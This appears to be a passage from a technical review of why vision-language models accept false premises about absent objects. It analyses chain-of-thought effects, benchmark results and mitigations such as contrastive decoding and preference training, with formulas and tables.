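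A probe can test for the first two. The third requires an intervention, and the usual one is activation patching. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in one targeted way and store its hidden states. They then repeat one of the runs with a single state replaced by its counterpart from the other. If M measures the output, for instance how strongly the model favours a denial over a position, then

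effect = M(run with the replaced state) − M(original run)

A large effect means that the replaced state carries information that the output depends on.

To test for an existence check, researchers could ask "Where is the chair?" about a photograph with a chair and about the same photograph with the chair edited out. If the model correctly answers that the edited photograph has no chair, they would run it on that photograph again, replacing its state at the word "chair" with the one from the original photograph. If the model now gives a position, its denial depended on information in the state at that word about whether a chair was there. The wording can't explain the change because it is the same in both runs.

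When the model wrongly gives a position, researchers would learn more by keeping the edited photograph and changing the question. They would take an internal state from the run with "Is there a chair?", which the model answers correctly, and insert it into the run with "Where is the chair?" If the model then rejects the premise, it had failed to produce or use something under the presupposing question that it did under the direct one. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) applies this design to colours. It keeps an image fixed, such as a blue strawberry, and varies whether the prompt calls for the visible colour or the usual one. It then counts how often replacing a state changes the model's top answer.

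The result of replacing a model's internal states can depend on which tokens' states are replaced. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) swapped states between runs on different images, such as a blue banana and a yellow one, in nine models. Replacing only the last token's state left 90% to 98% of answers unchanged, and replacing only the text tokens' states changed at most 2%. The effect came from replacing the image tokens' states. Models may process an object's existence differently from its colour, but a test that replaced only one token's state could miss a check that the model does perform.

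Experiments at this level of detail are feasible. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Rudman and colleagues identified attention heads responsible for prompt-induced hallucination in three models. The direct-question experiment would also need a control with the chair still in the photograph. If the state from "Is there a chair?" also made the model deny a visible chair, that state would carry a general bias towards "no" rather than the result of an existence check.

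## Whether step-by-step reasoning helps the check

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. For a question such as "Where is the chair?", these steps could help by letting the model first check whether the image contains a chair. That would turn an implicit question into an explicit one, which models answer better. But each sentence a model writes also becomes input for the next, so if the first is "I need to find the chair", the rest may assume there is a chair and misidentify another object as one.

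A little arithmetic shows how both can happen. For questions about absent objects, let s be the share of replies whose written steps note the absence. Let a be the share of those replies whose final answer also rejects the premise, and let b be the same share for the other replies. Then

premises rejected = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Writing out the check helps only if the model's final answer depends on the result. Suppose a model rejects 60% of false premises when it answers immediately (the numbers here are invented). When it reasons step by step, it notes that the object is absent 70% of the time. If it rejects the premise in 95% of those cases and 10% of the others, it rejects about 70% overall. If it rejects the premise in only 50% of the cases where it noted the absence, the overall rate is 38%, even though it noted the absence just as often.

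### "Let's think step by step" on HALLUCINOGEN

Seth and colleagues tested the simplest way to get written steps, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, on four models from 2023 and 2024. None of them was a reasoning model. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost on everyday objects.

| Model | Localization | Visual context | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
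| LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | 2.7 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 (2023) | 3.4 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2-VL (2024) | 2.2 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.2 (2024) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Accuracy fell in all twelve cases. For diseases, it also fell in all twelve cases, by 0.4 to 0.7 points. Those falls may be noise, because the paper's two tables of disease scores for the unmodified prompts differ by up to 0.7 points for the same model and task.

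The larger falls for everyday objects are probably not noise. If the extra sentence changed the outcome for 10% of the 3,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference would be at most √(0.1 ÷ 3,000), or about 0.6 points. They could still come from the scoring, though, because stray negative words pull scores towards 50% as replies get longer. With the 1% chance per token assumed earlier, LLaVA-1.5's fall on localization would follow if its replies had grown from 13 tokens to 21. (LLaVA-1.5's counterfactual score was already below 50% and still fell slightly, which stray words wouldn't explain.)

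Seth and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning increases hallucination. The direction of their results is consistent, but scores for everyday objects fell by an average of 1.9 points, about a tenth of what the same models lost when the question changed from explicit to implicit. The results better support a weaker claim, that asking these models to think step by step didn't make them check the premise.

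They suggest that errors accumulate over longer replies, but their own example doesn't quite fit this. When asked directly whether a chair is present, the model correctly says no. With the added sentence, it starts by listing four laptops, a backpack and a chair, then gives the chair a position. The mistake is already in the opening list, and the later steps only elaborate on it.

### Newspapers, magazines and false premises

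Wang and colleagues found a much larger effect on PVFH-Bench, with models trained to reason. They made its questions about lookalikes and other absent objects from 258 MSCOCO photographs, in three steps:

1. Qwen3.5-Plus, an Alibaba model, names one clearly visible object in a photograph and a different kind of object that it could be mistaken for at a glance. The second kind must not appear anywhere in the image. The instructions give lemon and lime, tennis ball and baseball, and crow and raven as examples of suitable pairs.
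2. A further prompt asks for an ordinary absent object, with no requirement that it resemble anything in the photograph.
3. Eight templates turn the absent objects into questions about position or relative size, such as whether the magazine is to the left or to the right of the newspaper.

Each photograph gets four questions. The averages below cover ten base models and five reasoning variants.

| Question | Example | Correct reply | Accuracy |
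|---|---|---|---|
| Present object, direct | "Is the newspaper in the image?" | Yes | 97.4% |
| Lookalike, direct | "Is the magazine in the image?" | No | 77.8% |
| Ordinary absent object, presupposed | "Is the television mainly in the upper half or the lower half?" | There is no television | 72.8% |
| Lookalike, presupposed | "Is the magazine mainly in the upper half or the lower half?" | There is no magazine | 43.5% |

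The models recognised the real objects almost perfectly, so the photographs themselves are not hard. Replacing an ordinary absent object with a lookalike lowered scores by 29 points with the same templates. HalluScope's plausible objects fit the scene, while PVFH-Bench's also resemble an object in it that a model can locate.

The design doesn't test every combination of resemblance and presupposition, because no question asks directly about an ordinary absent object ("Is the television in the image?"). The score on such questions would show whether a false premise lowers scores more when it concerns a lookalike. If that score were 95%, the premise would lower scores by 22 points for ordinary objects and 34 for lookalikes.

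### What reasoning changed

Wang and colleagues compared five of the models, two versions of ByteDance's Seed-2.0 and three Qwen models, with and without reasoning. Each cell in the table shows the accuracy without reasoning, followed by the accuracy with it.

| Model | Lookalike, direct | Ordinary object, presupposed | Lookalike, presupposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 79.8% → 78.3% | 93.8% → 63.2% | 74.8% → 36.8% |
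| Seed-2.0-Lite | 82.6% → 83.0% | 83.0% → 77.1% | 68.6% → 52.3% |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | 79.5% → 77.9% | 76.7% → 62.4% | 45.0% → 27.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.0% → 83.0% | 88.4% → 82.2% | 58.1% → 44.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.6% → 84.1% | 81.4% → 87.2% | 58.1% → 40.3% |
| Average | 79.3% → 81.2% | 84.7% → 74.4% | 60.9% → 40.2% |

When the image contained a lookalike for a missing object, reasoning made the models slightly better at answering direct questions about the lookalike, but much worse at answering questions that presupposed the missing object was there. Reasoning therefore didn't worsen the models' perception, and the harm depended on how the question was worded. The harm was greatest when the image contained a lookalike. Results were mixed for absent objects without one, and Qwen3-VL-8B rejected more of those false premises when it reasoned.

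In more than two thirds of the cases where the reasoning models accepted the lookalike's presence as a premise, they had earlier denied it correctly when asked directly. This mostly follows from the failure rates in the table, which average 59.8% on the presupposing questions and 18.8% on the direct ones. Even if the models failed the presupposing question on every image where they failed the direct one, 41.0% of images would still have a correct direct answer and a wrong later one, which is 69% of the presupposing failures. The result does confirm that misperception can't account for most of the errors.

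Wang and colleagues had a language model classify the reasoning behind these reversals. The most common fault was treating the real object as evidence for the absent one. Less often, the models assumed that the absent object existed without citing anything in the image. Their attention measurements also suggest that the models still used the real object but misidentified it, for example by taking the newspaper for a magazine. In 50 matched pairs of replies, attention to the real object per reasoning token was 93% as high under a false premise as under the direct question, and attention from the answer tokens was 17% higher.

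In one trace, Qwen3.5-Plus first describes the paper on a person's lap as "a newspaper or a large magazine". It then locates "the magazine/newspaper" and, without revisiting which of the two it is, gives a final answer that places the magazine in the lower half of the image.

### The missing licence plate

A second trace from Qwen3.5-Plus shows a different failure. The question is whether the licence plate is to the left or to the right of the street sign, and the photograph has no licence plate. The reasoning goes as follows:

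1. The model looks for something resembling a licence plate.
2. It notes that there is no actual licence plate, and that the user may be imagining one or referring to something similar.
3. It states that it is confident there is no plate, but that it has to answer the question.
4. It considers two substitutes. If the user means the "For Rent" sign, the answer is "right", and if the user means the "Chapman Court" sign, the answer is "left".
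5. It replies that the licence plate is to the right of the street sign.

The model checked whether the object existed and got the correct result. In the formula, this reply counts towards s but lowers a. Neither better visual perception nor longer reasoning would have helped. The final answer also leaves out everything useful in the trace, so someone who reads only that answer would think there is a licence plate, even though the model wrote in its trace that there isn't one.

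The second model output contains the check in plain words, so "the model didn't check" is too simple a description of what goes wrong. Two selected traces can't show how often each failure occurs.

### How well the result holds up

The most serious limitation is the either/or format, in which neither offered answer is ever correct. The format can't by itself explain the fall, because the models saw the same templates when they answered without reasoning. But reasoning could make a model follow the instructions more literally, as the line "I have to answer the question" in the licence-plate trace suggests. An open question such as "Where is the magazine?" might produce a smaller fall. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their questions don't cover all the ways misleading premises arise in conversation.

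Qwen3.5-Plus chose the object pairs and was then tested on them. It may have picked pairs that it could tell apart, which would help explain why it had the best score without reasoning. Its score also fell by far the most with reasoning, but the other four models' scores still fell by 16.5 points on average.

The sample size of 258 photographs is less of a problem. It gives a standard error of about 3.1 points for a score near 50%, and about 4.4 points for the difference between two independent scores. The smallest of the five falls is 14 points, more than three times the standard error of a difference, but most of the changes on direct questions are too small to interpret.

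Qwen3.5-Flash, another Qwen model, judged the replies. A person who graded 200 of them without seeing its verdicts agreed with it on 95.5% overall and on 92% of those involving presupposed lookalikes. Of 114 objects labeled absent that were checked, 113 were absent. Wang and colleagues then had OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini re-grade the ten base models. Replacing an ordinary absent object with a lookalike lowered their scores by 26.7 points with the first judge and 28.0 with the second, so that result doesn't depend on a Qwen judge.

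The second judge didn't re-grade the reasoning variants, which matters for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite. Its score on presupposed lookalikes without reasoning was 68.6% from the first judge but 54.3% from the second. The scores differed because the model often corrected the premise and then gave a position anyway, for a substitute or hypothetical object, and the first judge tended to accept such replies. With reasoning, the model scored 52.3% from the first judge, so most of its apparent fall could reflect how strictly a judge treats mixed replies. For the other four models, comparing the second judge's scores without reasoning to the first judge's scores with reasoning still gives falls of 13 to 35 points.

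The Qwen3-VL reasoning variants are separately trained models, so the comparison also captures anything else that training changed. Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner test on Qwen3.5-Plus and the two Seed models by comparing modes of the same model. Those three fell by 38, 16 and 18 points, respectively.

### Where reasoning seems to help

In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) compared the ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on 1,000 of POPE's adversarial yes-or-no questions, 500 of them about absent objects. The ordinary version wrongly affirmed 51 absent objects and the reasoning version 34, mostly because the reasoning version left 31.4% of the absent-object questions unresolved. Its error rate on the about 343 it settled was 9.9%, close to the ordinary version's 10.2% on all 500. Across all 1,000 questions, the reasoning version left 221 unresolved. With unresolved questions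 counted as wrong, its overall accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 87.4% for the ordinary version.

Another of Singal's results could mislead in the same direction. InternVL3-8B wrote out its reasoning for only half the questions. When it did, 6.0% of its "yes" answers were wrong, compared with 13.1% when it didn't. But the model itself determined which questions it reasoned through, and those may have been easier.

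*HalluWorld* (2026) found a clearer split between types of question, in tests where the prompt supplies the facts of a small world. On questions about what the model could read directly from the context, extended thinking reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate from 2.8% to 1.1% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 3.7% to 1.7%. On causal questions, which require working out what would happen next, it raised Sonnet's error rate from 19.7% to 24.0% and Opus's from 20.1% to 25.2%. *HalluWorld* suggests, but did not test, that extra reasoning on causal questions gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate states. HALLUCINOGEN's counterfactual prompts are a close parallel because they also ask the model to imagine a state, such as the scene with the car removed.

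Reasoning can also change the kind of mistake a model makes. On three visual benchmarks, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found more visual hallucination in reasoning models than in ordinary ones, but less visual neglect. On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, hallucination was 14.8% for reasoning models and 11.2% for ordinary ones, while neglect was 20.0% and 36.6%, respectively. A model that writes more about an image has more chances to use it and to misdescribe it. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one counts hallucination and the other counts neglect.

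For questions with false premises, the other evidence mostly agrees with PVFH-Bench. *When Slower Isn't Truer* (2025) compared three pairs of chat and reasoning models and found the reasoning models easier to mislead with false premises and other leading prompts about images. Research on text-only models is more mixed. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), reasoning raised factual accuracy by an average of 2% to 11%, but models still left 37% to 70% of false claims unchallenged when the question presupposed them most strongly. They also gave fewer neutral replies. Some reasoning traces recalled supporting arguments for the false claim, much as Qwen3.5-Plus found visual support for the magazine. In examples from *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), ordinary models soon pointed out that a mathematical problem lacked a necessary fact, while reasoning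 models wrote at length and then answered anyway.

### Whether longer reasoning is the cause

A common explanation is that a model relies less on the image as its reasoning gets longer. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on. The reasoning models hallucinated more on five perception tests. Their attention also shifted from the image toward the instructions, and this shift grew with the length of the reasoning.

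To test length itself, Liu and colleagues changed it while keeping the questions fixed. One of their methods, called steering, takes the average hidden state during long reasoning, subtracts the average during short reasoning, and adds a multiple of the difference, d, to the model's state:

new state = old state + α × d

A positive α lengthens the reasoning and a negative α shortens it. As the reasoning got longer, accuracy generally rose and then fell, and it peaked at shorter lengths on perception tests than on mathematical problems. The models did worse when their reasoning kept the usual format but had no content than when it was of normal length. So for these models some written reasoning was better than none, even though they did worse than the models they came from.

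This suggests that part of the harm comes from the training. Models trained first to imitate written reasoning and then with rewards for correct answers lost more accuracy on perception than models trained with rewards alone. Switching reasoning off in a model trained this way might not restore the original model's performance.

Other results also make reasoning length an unlikely main cause. Wang and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of the two Seed models from minimal to high and found no consistent improvement. Presupposed lookalikes were the hardest condition at every level. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks text-only models about things that don't exist, reasoning models hallucinated more than others, but GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium effort than at low. *MM-THEBench* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured hallucinations in the written reasoning of 14 models. It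 reports correlations with length for five of them, and the highest was 0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation.

Even a strong correlation might not mean that longer reasoning causes mistakes, since hard images may produce both. Singal's figures fit this explanation. Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning averaged 60 tokens when it correctly affirmed an object, 74 when it wrongly affirmed one, and 124 when it reasoned but never settled on an answer. In PVFH-Bench, reasoning was longer for false premises than for direct questions. The extra length may partly reflect the conflict between the question and the image, as it does in the licence-plate trace.

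### Looking at the image again

A model's written reasoning seems to matter for its answer. In *Seeing Through the Chain*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) used CHAIR to score the reasoning and answers of two reasoning models separately. When the reasoning mentioned absent objects, most of the answers did too, but otherwise they almost never did. Fang and colleagues treat this relation as causal, but a simple photograph would make both the reasoning and the answer accurate without one causing the other. Editing a sentence in the reasoning and letting the model continue would be a better test.

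The licence-plate trace is an exception to their pattern, because the model gave a false answer after reasoning accurately. CHAIR scores descriptions, and a request for a description doesn't name an absent object. Once the model has noted that there is no licence plate, nothing in the request pushes it to mention one. Accurate reasoning offers less protection when the question presupposes a plate, because the question itself pushes the model to mention it.

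Several methods send the model back to the image partway through. *Look-Back* (2025) trains models to verify a step against the picture, during the reasoning or after reaching a solution. This corrects an initial mistake in its five worked examples, but selected examples can't give a success rate. *From Perception to Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes a method that supplies the image information again later in the reasoning to counter fading attention. Other methods crop or enlarge part of the image. *Global Context or Local Detail?* (2026) warns that methods guided by a single object detector fail when the detector is wrong. If the detector mistook the newspaper for a magazine, such a method would enlarge the wrong evidence.

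A second look should help most when the model hasn't yet identified what is in the image, as with the paper on the person's lap. It helps little with the licence plate, because the model had already found that there was none.

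## Mitigation strategies and their costs

Having a model write out its reasoning doesn't reliably prevent errors caused by false premises. Researchers have also tried changing the prompt, the training or the decoding (how a model turns its scores for possible next tokens into text), or adding a separate check before or after the answer. These remedies often need extra computation and can make a model reject true premises as well.

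A short calculation shows when the trade is worthwhile. Suppose a remedy raises the share of false premises that a model rejects by g points, and lowers the share of true premises that it accepts by l points. If a share q of all questions have false premises, the model handles more premises correctly overall only when q × g is greater than (1 − q) × l, which means

q > l ÷ (g + l)

The right-hand side is the break-even share. For example, if the remedy gains 40 points on questions with false premises and loses 10 on the rest, it helps only if more than 20% of questions have false premises. The real share depends on who is asking. People rarely ask about something missing from a photograph they can see, but a blind person might often ask about something that isn't in the room.

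### Adding an instruction to the prompt

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Seth and colleagues tested this on HALLUCINOGEN by appending instructions such as "If car is not found in the image, your response should be 'no'," and averaged the results over five wordings. The table shows the change in accuracy on everyday objects, in percentage points.

| Model | Localization | Visual context | Counterfactual |
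|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | +0.9 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 (2023) | −1.2 | −0.8 | −1.3 |
| Qwen2-VL (2024) | −1.2 | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.2 (2024) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.3 |

Ten of the twelve scores fell slightly. For diseases, all twelve fell, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. These drops are surprising because the benchmark searches for negative words, so it detects a bare "no". mPLUG-Owl2 scored 50.1% on counterfactual prompts, but it would have scored about 88% if it had followed the instruction as well as it answers explicit questions.

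One possible reason is that the instruction is conditional. It specifies what the model should do if the car is missing, but not that the model should check for the car, so the check remains implicit, as it is in the question. The required reply is also awkward, since "no" doesn't answer "Where is the car?" or "What might replace the car?" These fairly old models may also follow a second instruction poorly. Seth and colleagues didn't test these explanations against each other.

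An instruction that does ask the model to check for the object had a much larger effect on a newer model. In their work on routing signals, Guo and colleagues began each question by telling the model to "carefully verify whether the image actually contains any" dog (or whatever the question mentions), and to say so if it doesn't. On photographs from GQA-Inpaint with the object edited out, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's accuracy rose from 37.2% to 83.2%. On the original photographs, it fell from 96.3% to 89.3%. The instruction therefore improves overall accuracy if the object is missing from more than about 13% of the images, the break-even share given by 7.0 ÷ (46.0 + 7.0).

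With the object removed, the vaguer instruction "Review the image carefully before answering" raised accuracy only to 39.0% on GQA-Inpaint, but from 66.8% to 79.8% on a second dataset, OBER. So a general request for care can help, but much less reliably than a request to verify a particular object.

The two experiments differ in the models, the images, the scoring and the position of the instruction as well as its wording, so the wording Seth and colleagues chose may not be the only reason for their result. Running both instructions on one model with the same images would settle whether it was. Still, Qwen3-VL's weights were the same with and without the instruction, so in many of the cases where it had accepted a false premise, it was able to detect that what the premise described was absent.

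### Contrasting the image with a noisy copy

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which Leng and colleagues published in 2024, changes how the model chooses each token. It is meant to reduce the influence of expectations that don't depend on the image, such as the co-occurrence prior. At each step of the answer:

1. The model reads the image and the text so far, and gives every possible next token a score.
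2. It does the same with a copy of the image that has random noise added to it.
3. The method combines the two scores for each token:

   new score = (1 + α) × score with the image − α × score with the noisy copy

4. It discards tokens that were very unlikely given the original image, and picks the next token from the rest.

The idea is that if a token scores highly even when the image is unreadable, its score must come from the text. Suppose a photograph shows a red cap, and the model scores "red" at 3 and "blue" at 2.5. Given the noisy copy, it scores "red" at 1 and "blue" at 2, perhaps because blue caps were common in its training data. With α = 1, the new scores are 5 for "red" and 3 for "blue", so the correct colour's lead grows from 0.5 to 2.

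This works less well for a cap that isn't there. Let m be the score for beginning a denial minus the score for beginning an answer that accepts the premise, and let m′ be the same difference with the noisy copy. The formula then gives

new difference = m + α × (m − m′)

VCD therefore helps only if the model favours denial more with the real photograph than with the noisy copy. But neither image shows a cap, so m and m′ may be nearly equal. If m is −1 and m′ is −1.1, the new difference with α = 1 is −0.9, and the model still describes the cap. If the noise makes the model more likely to say that it can't see a cap, VCD will make it more likely to accept the premise.

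The results fit this reasoning but don't prove it. When Khayatan and colleagues applied VCD to HalluScope's presupposing questions, the share of false premises rejected rose only from 5.9% to 7.7% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 58.0% to 58.4% for Qwen2-VL-7B.

LLaVA-1.5 answered direct questions less accurately with VCD. It recognised 86.5% of present objects, down from 94.9%, and correctly denied 79.1% of randomly chosen absent ones, down from 89.2%. Part of the drop may come from how tokens were chosen. Khayatan and colleagues sampled tokens at random for VCD, as its original implementation does, but always took the top-scoring token for the other methods. VCD also runs the model twice for each token, which roughly doubles the computation.

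Seth and colleagues discuss VCD and another decoding method, OPERA, and write that they evaluated such techniques extensively, but their published results include neither.

A model's own earlier words can cause it to name objects that aren't in the image, as when it writes "knife" and then adds a nonexistent fork. Causal Object-Aware Decoding, a 2026 method from Tan and colleagues, addresses this with evidence from an object detector. It runs the detector on the image and uses the detector's probabilities to draw several plausible lists of the image's contents. A copy of the model, fine-tuned to read such lists, predicts the next token once for each list. The method then combines these predictions with the original model's.

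In principle, a list of detected objects that doesn't include a cap could help a model reject a question about a cap. But the detector has a fixed set of categories, so when an object outside that set is missing from the list, this isn't evidence that it's missing from the image. Models can also ignore outside evidence, as some did in the tests with missing aeroplane parts. Tan and colleagues claim gains on captioning and question-answering benchmarks, which don't establish that the method helps with false premises. The method also takes a lot of computation, since every token needs a prediction for each list in addition to the original prediction.

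### Two early methods on HALLUCINOGEN

Seth and colleagues tested two methods from 2023 on LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-RLHF uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. LURE trains a separate model to rewrite replies that are likely to contain hallucinated objects.

| | Localization | Visual context | Counterfactual | Average |
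|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 82.2% | 59.5% | 47.3% | 63.0% |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 80.4% | 60.2% | 48.1% | 62.9% |
| LURE | 69.1% | 60.1% | 55.3% | 61.5% |

LLaVA-RLHF made almost no difference. LURE gained 8 points on counterfactual prompts but lost 13 on localization, so its average is slightly lower than the unmodified model's.

The loss could partly come from the scoring. If LLaVA-1.5 wrote "There is no clock in the image" and LURE rewrote this as a plain description of the room, the reply would lose its negative word and count as an affirmation. The paper doesn't give separate results for present and absent objects, which would help explain the change.

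Seth and colleagues write that the error on counterfactual prompts "increases by 21.09% for LLAVA-RLHF and 23.12% for LURE" as the tasks get harder. These figures don't follow from their table, where the error rate rises from localization to counterfactual prompts by 32.3 points for LLaVA-RLHF (a 165% relative increase) and 13.8 points for LURE (45%). By either measure the rise is much smaller for LURE, although the quoted figure for LURE is slightly larger. Their broader conclusion, that neither method solves the problem, still holds.

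### Training on pairs of replies

Neither of those methods was designed for false premises. Khayatan and colleagues built one that is, called HalluVL-DPO. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same question. For a question about high heels that aren't in the image, the chosen reply points out that there are none and the rejected reply describes them. Each training step works as follows:

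1. The model being trained computes the probability of each reply, and so does a frozen copy of the original model.
2. For each reply, r is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. It is positive if training has made the reply more likely.
3. The loss for the pair is

   loss = −w × log σ(β × (r_chosen − r_rejected))

   where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, β is 0.1, and w is the weight of the pair.
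4. The training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which widens the gap between the two replies.

Before training, both values of r are zero and the loss is 0.69 × w. If training doubles the probability of the chosen reply and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63 × w.

Khayatan and colleagues add a weight for each pair of replies to standard DPO. GPT-5 mini sets the weight to 1 if the replies mean nearly the same thing, 2 if they mention the same objects but differ in details, and 3 if one mentions an object that the other doesn't. The high-heels pair would get a 3. The researchers then divide each weight by the average for its type of question, so that no type dominates.

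The training images are synthetic. GPT-5 mini turned filtered web captions into prompts for an image generator and listed objects to leave out, and a detector checked what the generated images contained. Khayatan and colleagues then generated the replies with the model itself by adding hints to the questions. They used the reply to a correct hint ("there are no high heels") as the preferred one and the reply to an incorrect hint as the rejected one. This keeps both replies close to what the model would normally write, which makes DPO more effective.

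Training each model on 20,000 pairs took up to six hours on one graphics processor. A sixth of the pairs had questions with false presuppositions, and another sixth had questions with true presuppositions, where the rejected reply said the object was absent. The rest covered direct questions, descriptions and the attributes of objects that were present. The next table gives the share of correct answers on HalluScope, averaged over its two subsets.

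| Model | Present | Random absent | Plausible absent | Presupposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 94.9% | 89.2% | 58.5% | 5.9% |
| with Antidote, original settings | 93.7% | 90.7% | 60.1% | 39.9% |
| with Antidote, new settings | 94.9% | 88.3% | 53.9% | 81.8% |
| with HalluVL-DPO, no weights | 87.4% | 94.0% | 76.5% | 83.5% |
| with HalluVL-DPO | 84.3% | 95.2% | 81.3% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B (2024) | 93.3% | 96.6% | 85.3% | 58.0% |
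| with HalluVL-DPO, no weights | 93.4% | 96.1% | 83.3% | 80.4% |
| with HalluVL-DPO | 92.0% | 96.4% | 84.8% | 82.8% |

These are by far the largest gains on presupposing questions of any remedy so far. Most of the improvement comes from the training pairs; the weights added only 1.1 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 2.4 for Qwen2-VL.

Antidote, an earlier DPO method from 2025, also included false presuppositions in its training data. Its data and trained models aren't public, so Khayatan and colleagues rebuilt it. Their version scored 39.9% on presupposing questions with the original training settings and 81.8% with settings they found through their own search. Changing the settings therefore affected the score far more than switching between Antidote and HalluVL-DPO. HalluVL-DPO has a clearer advantage on direct questions about plausible absent objects (81.3% against 53.9%), though with it LLaVA-1.5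 missed 10 percentage points more of the objects that were present.

The effect on other abilities depended on the model. Qwen2-VL's scores on general tests barely changed, but LLaVA-1.5 lost about 12% of its score on the perception part of MME and 2.4 points on MM-Vet. The share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucinated object fell from 53% to 14.8%, but some of this may come from shorter captions. In one of the three kinds of description pairs used for training, Qwen2-VL's chosen replies were half as long as the rejected ones. Training on those pairs alone shortened its captions by more than 70%, so Khayatan and colleagues added the other two kinds.

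### How much over-rejection costs

HalluScope's presupposing questions can't measure over-rejection, but CP-Bench, which came with Antidote, can because it also has questions with true premises. The table shows the same models' results on CP-Bench and the break-even share for each.

| Model | False premises rejected | True premises accepted | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.5% | 100.0% | |
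| with Antidote, original settings | 27.7% | 90.3% | 26% |
| with Antidote, new settings | 78.5% | 70.5% | 27% |
| with HalluVL-DPO, no weights | 71.2% | 75.5% | 26% |
| with HalluVL-DPO | 73.5% | 72.4% | 27% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19.2% | 88.0% | |
| with HalluVL-DPO, no weights | 63.4% | 75.3% | 22% |
| with HalluVL-DPO | 75.0% | 69.6% | 25% |

Training LLaVA-1.5 with HalluVL-DPO improves its score by 73.0 points on questions with false premises and lowers it by 27.6 points on questions with true ones, so the trained model does better overall only if more than about 27% of questions have false premises. If 10% do, the original model handles 90% of premises correctly and the trained one 73%.

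The trained models lost about a third of a point on true premises for every point they gained on false ones. A model that denied objects at random would lose a full point, so the training did more than make the models deny objects more often. But the four versions of LLaVA-1.5 have almost the same break-even share, even though they reject from 28% to 79% of false premises. This suggests that the methods differ mainly in how much they increase denial, and much less in how well they teach the model to tell true premises from false ones.

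In another experiment with a similar result, Khayatan and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on 9,000 pairs that GPT-5 mini had scored 2, and separately on 9,000 that it had scored 3. The model trained on the pairs with the starker contrast rejected 81% of false presuppositions on HalluScope, compared with 64% for the other model, but it recognised 75% of the objects that were present, compared with 88%.

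After training, Qwen2-VL still recognised 92% of the objects present in HalluScope's images when asked directly, one percentage point less than before, but its acceptance of true premises on CP-Bench fell by 18 percentage points. It may have learned to reject questions that presuppose an object even when it recognises the object, which would be the reverse of the original failure. The two benchmarks use different objects, so confirming this would require asking directly about each CP-Bench object.

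CP-Bench's scoring affects these figures. A reply to a question with a true premise passes if it treats the object as present, even if it gets the colour wrong, so the original LLaVA-1.5's 100% doesn't mean that its answers were right. Declining to answer counts as a denial, so a trained model that says it can't make out the colour of a distant car would count as over-rejecting, and the figures may overstate the loss.

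The break-even share also treats the two errors as equally bad. Someone who reads that there is no cap when they can see one will simply ignore the answer, while someone who can't see the image may act on an invented object. If accepting a false premise is c times as harmful as denying a true one, the condition becomes

q > l ÷ (c × g + l)

With c = 5, the break-even share for LLaVA-1.5 falls from 27% to 7%.

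### Rewarding the check or removing the premise

Two other training methods approach the problem differently. In *Judge Before Answer*, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to analyse the question's premise in writing before it answers. They first fine-tuned it on worked examples, and then used a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO:

1. The model writes several replies to the same question.
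2. Each reply earns a reward for following the format, for giving the right final answer, and for sound reasoning, which another language model judges.
3. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the standard deviation.
4. Training makes replies with above-average rewards more likely, and the others less likely, while a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

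The reward for reasoning is unusual. Li and colleagues added it to discourage reasoning that contradicts the model's own conclusion, as happened with the licence plate.

Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning raised overall accuracy on the benchmark from 75.9% to 79.5%. By the calculation used earlier for the untrained models, the share of false premises recognised rose from about 64% to 70%, while the share of true premises wrongly rejected stayed at 11% to 12%. The gain is modest, but unlike the gains from DPO, it came without a measurable increase in over-rejection. It may not carry over to other questions, since the same automated pipeline generated both the training and the test questions. The published results also don't separate the effect of the reinforcement learning from that of the fine-tuning.

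Shen and colleagues avoid premises altogether. Their method, CaptionOPD, trains a model by letting it learn from a better view of the same image:

1. The model, as the student, looks at a full photograph with a red box around one region, and describes what is in the box. One of eleven fixed prompts asks for a general description or for a particular aspect, such as colours, text or the number of parts.
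2. A slowly updated copy of the model, the teacher, looks at an enlarged crop of the region and gives its own probabilities for each token of the student's description.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards a target based on the teacher's.

For general descriptions, the student computes its probabilities in the last step from the photograph without the box. The first sentence, which usually names the object, only indicates what the rest is about, so the student learns to find the object by itself.

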